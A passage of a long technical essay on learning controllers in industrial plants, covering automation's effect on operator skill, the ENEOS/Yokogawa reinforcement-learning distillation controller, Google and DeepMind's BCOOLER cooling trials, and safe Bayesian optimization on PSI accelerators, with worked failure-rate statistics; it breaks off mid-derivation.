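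The evidence for prioritized alarms is somewhat better. In the flood, the group with prioritized alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group with basic ones, although about the same number of alarms went off for each. But this was one of 31 comparisons, so a few such differences would be likely by chance.

In both models, the number of alarms was one of the two best predictors of error, while the speed of a participant's first reaction did not predict it. This fits what happened at Milford Haven, but alarms may be both a cause and a result of errors, since mistakes also set off more alarms.

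These sessions were too short to show how skill fades over months. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* discusses another experiment, which tested how working with advanced process control affects manual skill. Advanced process control is a layer of software that adjusts the ordinary control loops. Performance dropped almost immediately and then levelled off. People normally forget skills more slowly, so the early drop may have more to do with losing track of the process, the second of Bainbridge's concerns. If so, occasional simulator training would help less than keeping operators involved in the running plant. The participants were again students. The researchers expected experienced operators to show the same pattern, but with different numbers.

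### The case for automating anyway

Automation also removes human errors and workload, and it should be compared with real operators, who are not always alert. The Milford Haven staff were reluctant to shut down a unit and kept it running when they should have stopped it. An automatic shutdown would not have depended on their decision. Bainbridge herself favoured automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and considered it necessary for failures that develop within seconds. She also cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators of easily controlled processes had less stress and better health, whether control was manual or automatic.

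Automation makes a plant safer only if it reduces the number of upsets by more than it weakens operators' response to them. Suppose a manually run plant has ten upsets a year and its well-practised operators mishandle 1 in 100, HSE's best-case rate. The plant then has 0.1 failures a year. If automation cuts the upsets to one a year but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 1 in 10, the plant runs more smoothly but still has 0.1 failures a year. It would become safer if automation cut upsets further or the operators stayed in practice.

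The reply also assumes that designers can foresee the upsets. Existing methods for automatically steering a plant through a fault depend on fault models that engineers specified in advance, as *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) points out, so people still have to diagnose new or combined faults. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human performance as indispensable, because procedures and automation would seldom work without people adapting them. At Milford Haven, a storm, a stuck valve and a misleading indication occurred together, and a designer could have provided for each of them but hardly for every combination.

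Some measures help in either case. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process manually for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. In 2009, Gandhi and Mhaskar proposed "safe parking", which moves a disturbed process to an intermediate safe operating point instead of shutting it down at once. A self-optimizing controller could similarly return to conservative, well-known settings at the first sign of trouble, so that operators take over a plant they recognize and have time to think.

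### What accident records can show

Accident reports would be the most direct evidence on whether learning controllers cause emergencies that operators cannot handle. The main public collections are the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigations, the European Union's eMARS database of major industrial accidents, France's ARIA database and the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. If a search of all four found no process accident attributed to a learning controller, that would be weak evidence that these controllers are safe.

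Few plants use such controllers, so few accidents are likely. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, then N years of operation without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N a year. A hundred controllers that each ran for three years without an accident could still have a rate of one accident per hundred years of operation. Showing from operating history alone that the heated tank meets its target of five ruptures in a million years would take 600,000 years of operation without a rupture.

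An accident that did involve a learning controller might also be hard to find. HSE lists the causes of the Milford Haven explosion under headings such as control systems, maintenance procedures and control room design, which would not show whether a controller had learned its settings. A CSB investigation can be similarly broad. The contributing factors exida lists from the CSB's report on a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma, which killed five workers, are failings in alarm management. If an optimizer had pushed a plant closer to its limits before an accident, investigators might record only the alarms and the operators' response.

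Near misses would be more informative than accidents because they are more common, but companies rarely publish them. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some errors are reported more readily than others and experts disagree about what caused them. An owner could instead log the settings and the reason whenever an operator overrides or switches off the controller.

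## Reinforcement learning on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has moved two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022. This is the longest public record of reinforcement learning directly controlling a chemical plant. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of plant control systems. Operators used to do this task by hand, and they still take over if the controller fails.

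### Two valves every 15 minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from other hydrocarbons. These boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so a small disturbance in the heat supply or liquid level can spoil the product. Some of the heat is waste heat from other processes, which is free but varies, and the rest comes from boiler steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature also disturbs the column.

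Operators had to keep the level steady and the butadiene within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflict because using more waste heat saves steam but exposes the column to fluctuations in other units. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day. Attempts to automate the task with the plant's DCS and with advanced process control had failed. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well.

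### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 from a method for training robots. Reinforcement learning can need millions of trials, but Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, reports in *Case Study* that FKDPP needed only about 30 to learn to run a simulated vinyl acetate plant with four valves and nine sensors.

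Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can move in one update. The algorithm estimates the long-run reward Q of each valve movement in a given state, then adjusts the probability of choosing that movement. In simplified form,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × Q)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose a valve can close a little, stay put or open a little, with equal probability, and the estimates are 0, 0 and 1. With η = 1, the probability of opening rises from 33% to 58%. An algorithm that always took the best-looking movement would go straight to 100%, perhaps because of noise in a single trial.

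The kernel part estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states that the algorithm has already tried. The factorial part treats each valve separately, so for four valves with five possible movements each, the algorithm evaluates 20 individual movements instead of 625 combinations. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applied reinforcement learning to a large simulated plant as a first step towards real ones. A follow-up, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022), aimed at steady improvement even when engineers choose the learning parameters badly.

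Yokogawa has described the reward for the Yokkaichi column only in general terms. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building process-control knowledge into the reward. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says the software receives a reward as the process approaches the desired result and a coded penalty as it moves away. The project's stated aims imply that the reward covered level, quality and the use of waste heat, but they don't indicate how much weight each received.

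Those weights matter for safety because a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. If a reward subtracted one point for each hour the level spent outside its band and added one point for each tonne of steam saved, the controller would gain by leaving the band for an hour whenever this saved more than a tonne. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control, and *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) stresses the need for safety constraints. At Yokkaichi, the engineers put fixed limits outside the learned model.

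### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 with a simulator of the column. FKDPP typically builds its control model in about 30 learning trials on such a simulator, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa. Learning is a small part of the work, and Gopalakrishnan says a typical project takes one to two years because the model needs thorough testing before it can control anything.

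For the engineering review, the team ran the trained model on past plant data. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document, specifies a year of data from the real equipment. The team checked whether the model was stable and what it did when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). A replay can reveal a bad command, but not how the column would respond to it. The team also ran the model on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the engineers went back to training the model.

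For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team could now see how the real column responded, with a person checking every step. But the settings that operators rejected, presumably the most unusual ones, were not tested on the column until closed-loop control began.

The controller started on 17 January 2022 and set the valves directly instead of choosing setpoints for a PID loop. Sakura said the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted the controller's commands, and the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed in place.

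Operators could also switch the AI off, but they were hesitant to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the test from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They left it running, and it caused no trouble. Still, the companies wanted an uninterrupted run, and an operator who feels the need to ask permission may lose time. The Milford Haven staff were also reluctant to shut down their unit. An off switch protects a plant better if operators know in advance that nobody will blame them for using it.

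Switching the AI off also means that operators must control the column by hand again, since conventional automation never handled the task well. They had recent practice in 2022, but after four years of mostly watching, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described is a concern, and newer staff may never have run the column by hand. Her remedy, regular periods of manual control, would use some extra steam.

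### Steam, quality and the companies' evidence

The first test lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or off-spec product. The companies had set the threshold for success at 30 days. The test ended on 21 February 2022 because the plant had a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Hasegawa writes that product quality equalled that of average periods of normal operation, and that the column had already met its specifications most of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the controller could match the operators on quality for a month, but weak evidence that it could do better.

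The plant restarted in April, and the controller ran for most of the following year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and kept the column stable as the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Control Global's article adds that by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, with no model-related problems, according to Sakura.

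A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline for the 40% steam reduction as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, apply the same 40% to the whole column's steam consumption, even though they also work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. If level control accounted for only half of the column's steam, the overall saving would be 20%. The figure also comes from comparing different periods, so if neighbouring units supplied more waste heat in the later period, steam use would have fallen under any controller.

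A large saving has a plausible explanation, though. The operators told Yokogawa that the controller can work both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. They also said that it keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%.

All these results come from the owner and the vendor, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article. The ministries' document is more independent, but it dates from March 2021, when operators still decided every setting. It applies guidelines for assessing AI in plant safety, and the two managers who arranged the project had met on the committee that wrote them. Their committee work probably improved the project, but it also means the test was not independent.

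Four years of routine operation are good evidence that the controller is useful, and more persuasive than the announcements. A controller that regularly spoiled butadiene or upset the column would cost ENEOS Materials money every day, and its staff could switch it off. The same record is much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous failures, because they would cause no losses until one happened.

### Frozen or still learning?

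Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Donepudi and colleagues also write that it resumed operation without retraining, but in the same article they compare FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning". If the controller at Yokkaichi were literally constantly learning, it would be an adaptive model.

The technical descriptions suggest that the model is frozen after training. Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa trains its software on a separate system and then installs a small program that exchanges data with the DCS. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, a product page for a related controller, also describes learning on a simulator before installation. It warns that learning does not guarantee the best control model.

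Yokogawa has let FKDPP learn on live equipment in a less hazardous setting. At the company's semiconductor plant in Komagane, FKDPP experimented with the heating and ventilation system during a production outage. After about 20 iterations, it could run the system well enough for production. Kanokogi reports that FKDPP kept refining its model through 2020 and that consumption of liquefied petroleum gas fell by 3.6%. The accounts of the distillation column don't mention any learning on live equipment.

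Engineers could still replace the frozen model. According to Yokogawa's interviews with the plant staff, a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, and the engineers were working on another. They planned to return to the current version if the next one failed. The April replacement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same model continued after the shutdown. The old model may have still worked on the modified plant and been replaced anyway, or the announcement may refer to both versions as one model.

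Engineers probably replace the controller from time to time with a retrained version, rather than letting it learn during operation. Keeping the old version available is a sensible precaution. Each new version still needs its own tests and approval under change control, and the first test, which lasted 840 hours, covered a version that the plant no longer uses.

### What 35,000 hours can prove

Four years are about 35,000 hours. Suppose the controller had no dangerous failure in that time. With independent failures at a constant rate λ, the probability of a clean record over T hours is

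P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

This drops to 5% at a rate of about 3/T, the same 95% upper bound as for accident records. For 35,000 hours, the bound is about 8.6 in 100,000 hours. An owner's risk analysis may assume a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, so the operating record alone does not justify even that rate.

| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Equivalent to one failure in |
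|---|---|---|
| 840 | 360 in 100,000 hours | 12 days |
| 35,000 | 9 in 100,000 hours | 16 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 11 years |

The evidence in the last row would take one column 34 years to collect, or nine similar columns about four years. The bound of one failure every 16 months is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If the controller's true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000 hours, it would have a 70% chance of running four years without a failure. If the rate were five times as high, the chance would still be 17%, so a four-year record without failures is not enough to distinguish the two rates with any confidence.

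The calculation also makes two assumptions that favor the controller. It assumes that the column ran without a break, although maintenance would reduce the total hours only slightly. More importantly, it assumes that the absence of "model-related problems" means the absence of dangerous failures. The plant could have run normally despite a controller failure if the rule-based limits blocked a dangerous command or an operator corrected one in time. One such event in 35,000 hours would raise the upper bound to about 14 in 100,000 hours. Counts of blocked commands and manual interventions would therefore be better evidence about the controller than total running time.

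The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful as well. A pump may wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but a frozen model gives a wrong command whenever the column reaches a state that its rule handles incorrectly. Thousands of hours in familiar conditions are little evidence of how the controller will perform in an unusual one. If a particular combination of cold weather and feed composition has occurred once a year, the controller has been tested on it only four times. At the same confidence level, four successes rule out only failure probabilities above 53% per occurrence. Evidence from one version of the model also may not apply to its replacement.

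The bound does not account for the simulator tests, the engineering review or the six months of manual entry. These are good reasons to expect a lower failure rate, and a formal analysis could include them as prior evidence. The engineers would then have to show that the simulator reproduces the conditions in which failures are likely, which are often those for which a plant has the least data.

Independent safety layers make the plant less dependent on this argument. Suppose the owner accepts one dangerous overfilling of the column in 10,000 years. If the controller causes 0.1 dangerous failures a year, the other layers together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. At the upper bound of about 0.75 failures a year, they would have to reduce it by a factor of 7,500. Engineers can test a high-level shutdown directly by simulating a high reading and checking that the valve closes. The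 result remains valid after someone installs a new AI model, provided that the model does not trigger the shutdown more often or cause faster upsets.

The rule-based limits around the AI do not automatically count as such a layer, since they may rely on the same level sensor as the controller.

### Advice and direct control at other plants

Yokogawa has since extended FKDPP to Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers directly run the removal of acid gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The companies again trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco's Fahili Gas Plant* reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas. According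 to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, a detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project. Several learned controllers on one unit can disturb each other, so testing each one separately would not be enough.

ENEOS Corporation's refinery in Kawasaki uses a different system, developed with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. It has run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also describes its use on a crude distillation unit with 24 key operating factors and 930 sensors. The ministries' 2021 document lists among its requirements for this system that it indicate when the plant has moved outside the range covered by the system's training. This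 safeguard is useful for any frozen model, although the system can misjudge whether conditions are familiar.

The deployments announced in 2026 differ in how much control they leave to people. In June, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition at Borouge's complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept that combines recommendations with automated decisions. The system's operating hours will be hard to interpret unless Honeywell reports the two separately, because a person can catch a bad recommendation before it affects the plant.

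Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS system, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, recommends efficient settings within seconds, and the operator decides whether to use them. It relies on fast models that engineers trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. In November 2026, Evonik reported that the first applications used about 6% less steam per unit of product. The reduction at Yokkaichi was 40%, but the baselines and processes are too different to show how much direct control adds. Operators who approve settings all day may start to accept them without much thought, so a plant that relies on this check should record how often its operators reject a recommendation and why.

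## Cooling plants run by a controller retrained in operation

In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let software directly control the cooling of several data centres. They later tested a successor in commercial buildings and retrained it every day on the results of its own decisions. Because a new version could take over every day, no version built up a long operating record. By contrast, the distillation column at ENEOS Materials apparently runs on a fixed model that engineers replace from time to time.

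A cooling plant is a fairly safe place to retrain a controller in operation. Temperatures change over minutes, a fixed controller can take over, and a mistake usually causes discomfort or lost computing time rather than deaths.

### From recommendations to direct control

At first the software only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

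Google reported a saving of 40% of cooling energy, or 15% of the PUE overhead (the part of the PUE above 1). In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, that would cut total energy use by about 1.6%. Google supported the claim with a chart of one typical day on which engineers switched the recommendations on and off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticized the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres with model predictive control.

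Google's operators said that the recommendations had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the next version therefore acted directly. Every five minutes, it read the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best permitted ones to the plant.

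Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks its choice against limits that the operators set, and the local control system then checks the commands against its own limits. Software monitors the plant continuously for violations and moves it smoothly to a neutral state if one occurs. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and ordinary on-site rules take over whenever it is off. Most of these safeguards lie outside the neural networks, so retraining leaves them unchanged, but it can worsen the confidence estimate, which comes from the learned model itself.

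Over nine months, the improvement on historical efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the additional data. But a comparison with past performance cannot rule out other causes, such as software fixes or changes to the plants.

### The 2022 trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, BCOOLER, in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site has a chiller plant that supplies cold water for cooling indoor air. Chillers remove heat from the water by refrigeration, and cooling towers release that heat outside. Trane's ordinary controller follows fixed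 rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing setpoints. BCOOLER made most of those decisions instead, and the existing control loops carried them out.

It had 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature, the flow of water to the cooling towers and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes, it took 50 sensor readings and generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed constraints on its commands. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. Where a measurement had an upper limit, BCOOLER kept the combination only if

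average of the ten predictions + their standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 7.0 °C and the ten networks' predictions average 6.8 °C. The check accepts the combination of settings if the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and rejects it if they have one of 0.3 °C. It does not catch the error if all ten networks agree on a wrong value, which can happen because they learn from the same data.

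BCOOLER then usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored instead, picking at random among promising combinations. To collect data where the predictions were uncertain, it gave a bonus to combinations on which the networks disagreed. These exploratory choices had to pass the same constraint check. Every day, the system collected about 300 new samples and retrained the networks.

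*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies BCOOLER as reinforcement learning. It does not classify Google's data-centre system that way unless a public primary source establishes that the system was more than predictive control, although Luo and colleagues describe the two systems' core algorithms as similar. Retraining matters more for oversight than the label, because it would raise the same problems in a predictive controller.

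For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. This design gives much stronger evidence than Google's earlier comparison with historical performance. The results may understate the saving at an average plant, because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs close to capacity. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they are weak evidence about savings at a summer peak.

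The savings grew during one of the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or autumn weather could explain the increase. They did not have time to run a frozen version of the controller alongside the retrained one, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from retraining.

BCOOLER could guarantee that its commands met 59 constraints by checking them before sending anything. It could only predict whether measurements would meet another 24 constraints, and it sometimes violated these, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some limits were too tight for either controller. The comparison may make BCOOLER look slightly better than it was, because the plant could automatically return to the ordinary controller when BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance. The plant also switched back when BCOOLER found no permitted action. Trane then had to turn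 AI control back on by hand.

### Bad sensors, conflicting rules and changing modes

Some sensors stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Some used different units from the constraints, and others drifted slowly until a technician recalibrated them, which changed their readings overnight.

In one example, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because it let the plant use its full permitted range. But the disagreement between the sensors did not show which one was right. If the main sensor read too low, the water was too warm. And if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F until the networks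 learned the new relationship. The automatic return to ordinary control could catch this error, but not a faulty main sensor if it relied on that sensor.

The plant managers had never needed to write all their constraints as formulas. Some constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and others forbade settings that the ordinary controller used. The team found these problems partly by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the constraints. An owner should treat each relaxation as a change to the plant, because an optimizer tends to move towards its limits. Engineers also changed the software between BCOOLER and the equipment several times during the trials, so a command could have a different effect than it had in the training data.

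In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, a mode with different settings and constraints. BCOOLER always produced commands for both modes, and the plant ignored those that did not apply. Switching chillers on and off was harder to handle. To protect the equipment, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers.

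One of the most serious faults was that early networks often ignored the settings completely and predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. The ordinary controller had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about their effects. The usual measure of prediction accuracy did not reveal the fault because the predictions were accurate, even though they were useless for choosing settings. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what experts expected. They eventually trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much.

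### Testing a model that changes every day

Three months of alternate days include about 45 days of AI control, and with daily retraining, a different version of the model could run the plant on each of those days. If a version runs for 24 hours without a failure, the 95% bound used for the ENEOS column rules out only failure rates above one every eight hours. The records of earlier versions are some evidence about the current one, since each version resembles the last, but retraining can still make the model worse.

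The controller's choice of settings also determines which data it learns from. If one unusual afternoon makes a good setting look bad, the controller avoids that setting and collects no data to correct the mistake. Exploration helps only with settings that the current networks predict to be safe and promising. Months of mild weather leave the networks with little information about a heat wave, however often they are retrained.

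Luo and colleagues turned a few dozen expected relationships into automatic tests. One test checked how predicted energy use responded when a chiller's setpoint moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. The average error across the tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. Such tests can run automatically on every version, but they miss relationships that nobody thought of, and a good average can hide one dangerous error. It would be safer to reject any version that fails a safety-related test, whatever its average.

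Replaying stored data through a new version, as the engineers at ENEOS Materials did, is also quick. In a trial without control, also called shadow mode, the new version receives live data and computes commands, but the plant only logs them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, places this step after tests with real control hardware and before a phased introduction. Shadow mode can reveal faulty inputs and commands that operators would reject, at no risk to the plant. Like a replay, it cannot reveal how the new version's commands would affect the plant. If the model changes daily, the tested version would also be replaced before a week-long trial ended.

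Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, estimate the missing effects with a digital twin, a simulation updated with live measurements. Candidate controllers run in the twin first, and experts verify them. The method saved up to 4.09% of energy on a real data centre's cooling system without breaking service requirements. The twin is probably least accurate in conditions the plant has seldom experienced, where testing would be most valuable. Because the twin changes too, engineers have to keep checking it as well as the controller.

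A staged release lets a new version of the controller run one plant or a narrow range of settings, and extends its control only after good results. This limits the damage from errors that appear quickly. Faults that depend on rare weather or on another plant's equipment can still go undetected, and daily retraining leaves hardly any time for stages.

Automatically restoring the previous version works only if something detects the fault. The old version may also no longer suit the plant, for instance if a technician has since recalibrated a sensor. Google and the BCOOLER team instead returned control to fixed rules, which are more predictable because retraining does not change them. Whichever controller takes over still starts with the plant in the state the last one left it, so Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after each handover.

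An owner could gain time for all these checks by retraining daily but installing a new version only once a month. Some owners may not need to retrain in service. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on fixed historical records. Because these records covered a narrow range, they built physical knowledge into the model, such as which cooling units affect which sensors. In 2,000 hours of experiments at a working data centre, they report savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits. These results show that large savings are possible without daily retraining, although ageing equipment would eventually require a new version. The percentages cannot be used to judge whether this method is better than BCOOLER, because the two were measured against different baselines.

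### Learning in service in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether Google still retrains its own cooling controller in service. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system as "continuously adapting", but the same article misreports the 15% cut in PUE overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, meaning the whole data centre would use less energy than its computers alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the evidence for BCOOLER as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. Trane Technologies has announced research on model predictive control that uses neural networks for its forecasts.

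Evidence is also thin in the wider industry, where *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve. Operators have also become more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline largely to growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand.

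The clearest claim that a controller learns while in operation comes from Phaidra, a company led by Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements. Phaidra controls liquid cooling in data centres built for AI, where thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026) explains that a PID controller responds three to five minutes late because it reacts only after the coolant has warmed up. Phaidra's controller uses the computers' power consumption as an early signal and responds in less than ten seconds.

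Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes how engineers trained a controller in simulation and how it then improved "without human intervention" over several hours of learning on a working system. In 2026 the company reported that its controller had reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. The cloud company CoreWeave is now extending the controller across its liquid-cooled data centres. Phaidra's product page *Liquid Cooling Agent* still advertises continuous adaptation to changing workloads and ageing hardware. These are a vendor's claims, and they don't specify how often the installed controllers change or what tests each change has to pass.

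According to the investment-research site Sacra, Phaidra's system trains in shadow mode before it takes control, and the original control sequences take over if the network connection fails or sensors drift. This fallback can become less safe as the learned controller improves. Phaidra promotes its controller's smaller temperature overshoots, about 1 °C instead of 5 to 6 °C, as a reason to run the coolant warmer and save energy. If an operator raises the coolant temperature by 4 °C and PID control then has to take over during a surge in computing, the coolant would peak about 4 °C higher than it did before the plant had a learned controller. The processors would slow down to avoid damage, so the likely harm is lost computing time. The operator should still test the fallback at the new temperature, because its earlier record comes from running with cooler coolant.

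## Safe Bayesian optimization on a particle accelerator

BCOOLER's check, which added one standard deviation to each prediction, sometimes failed to keep the cooling plant within its limits. Safe Bayesian optimization uses a similar check but comes with a proof that violations are unlikely if certain assumptions hold. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

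Since 2019, researchers from ETH Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre, have tested algorithms derived from SafeOpt on two particle accelerators. Accelerators suit such tests because a measurement takes seconds at most and an interlock stops the beam when too many particles stray from it. A mistake therefore usually wastes only beam time, although it can damage the machine.

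### The accelerators and their limits

PSI's High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) produces a proton beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. Protons that leave their intended path strike the equipment, heat it and make it radioactive. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) let software adjust the quadrupoles, the magnets that focus the beam, in a section near the start of the machine. The software could change each magnet's current by up to 2 amperes in either direction, which is also the range operators typically use. It was set to minimize a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals while keeping 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and collimators, below their limits. Where a signal had a warning level, the researchers used that as the limit instead of the level at which the interlock stops the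 beam.

The other machine, SwissFEL, turns fast electrons into short X-ray pulses. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes tuning up to 40 of its settings at once to raise the energy of the pulses. A companion paper, *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, lists the 40 settings as 24 target positions for the beam, 5 quadrupoles and 11 gaps in the undulators, the magnet rows in which the electrons emit X-rays. Stray electrons can slowly demagnetize the undulators, but the loss monitors were not available at the time, so the safety constraint was a minimum pulse energy. This constraint protects the users' experiments but not the machine. The 2022 experiments added limits on beam loss.

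### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every setting. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula called the kernel specifies how quickly this similarity decreases as the settings get further apart.

Suppose the heated tank is a closed vessel with a pressure limit of 10 bar. Before any measurement, the model predicts 10 bar at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 2 bar, so it treats all untested settings as unsafe. Engineers then measure 9.2 bar at 60 °C. With a common kernel, the pressures at two temperatures d degrees apart have the correlation

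ρ = exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the pressure changes substantially. If the measurement has no noise, the new prediction is

mean = 10 + ρ × (9.2 − 10)

standard deviation = 2 × √(1 − ρ²)

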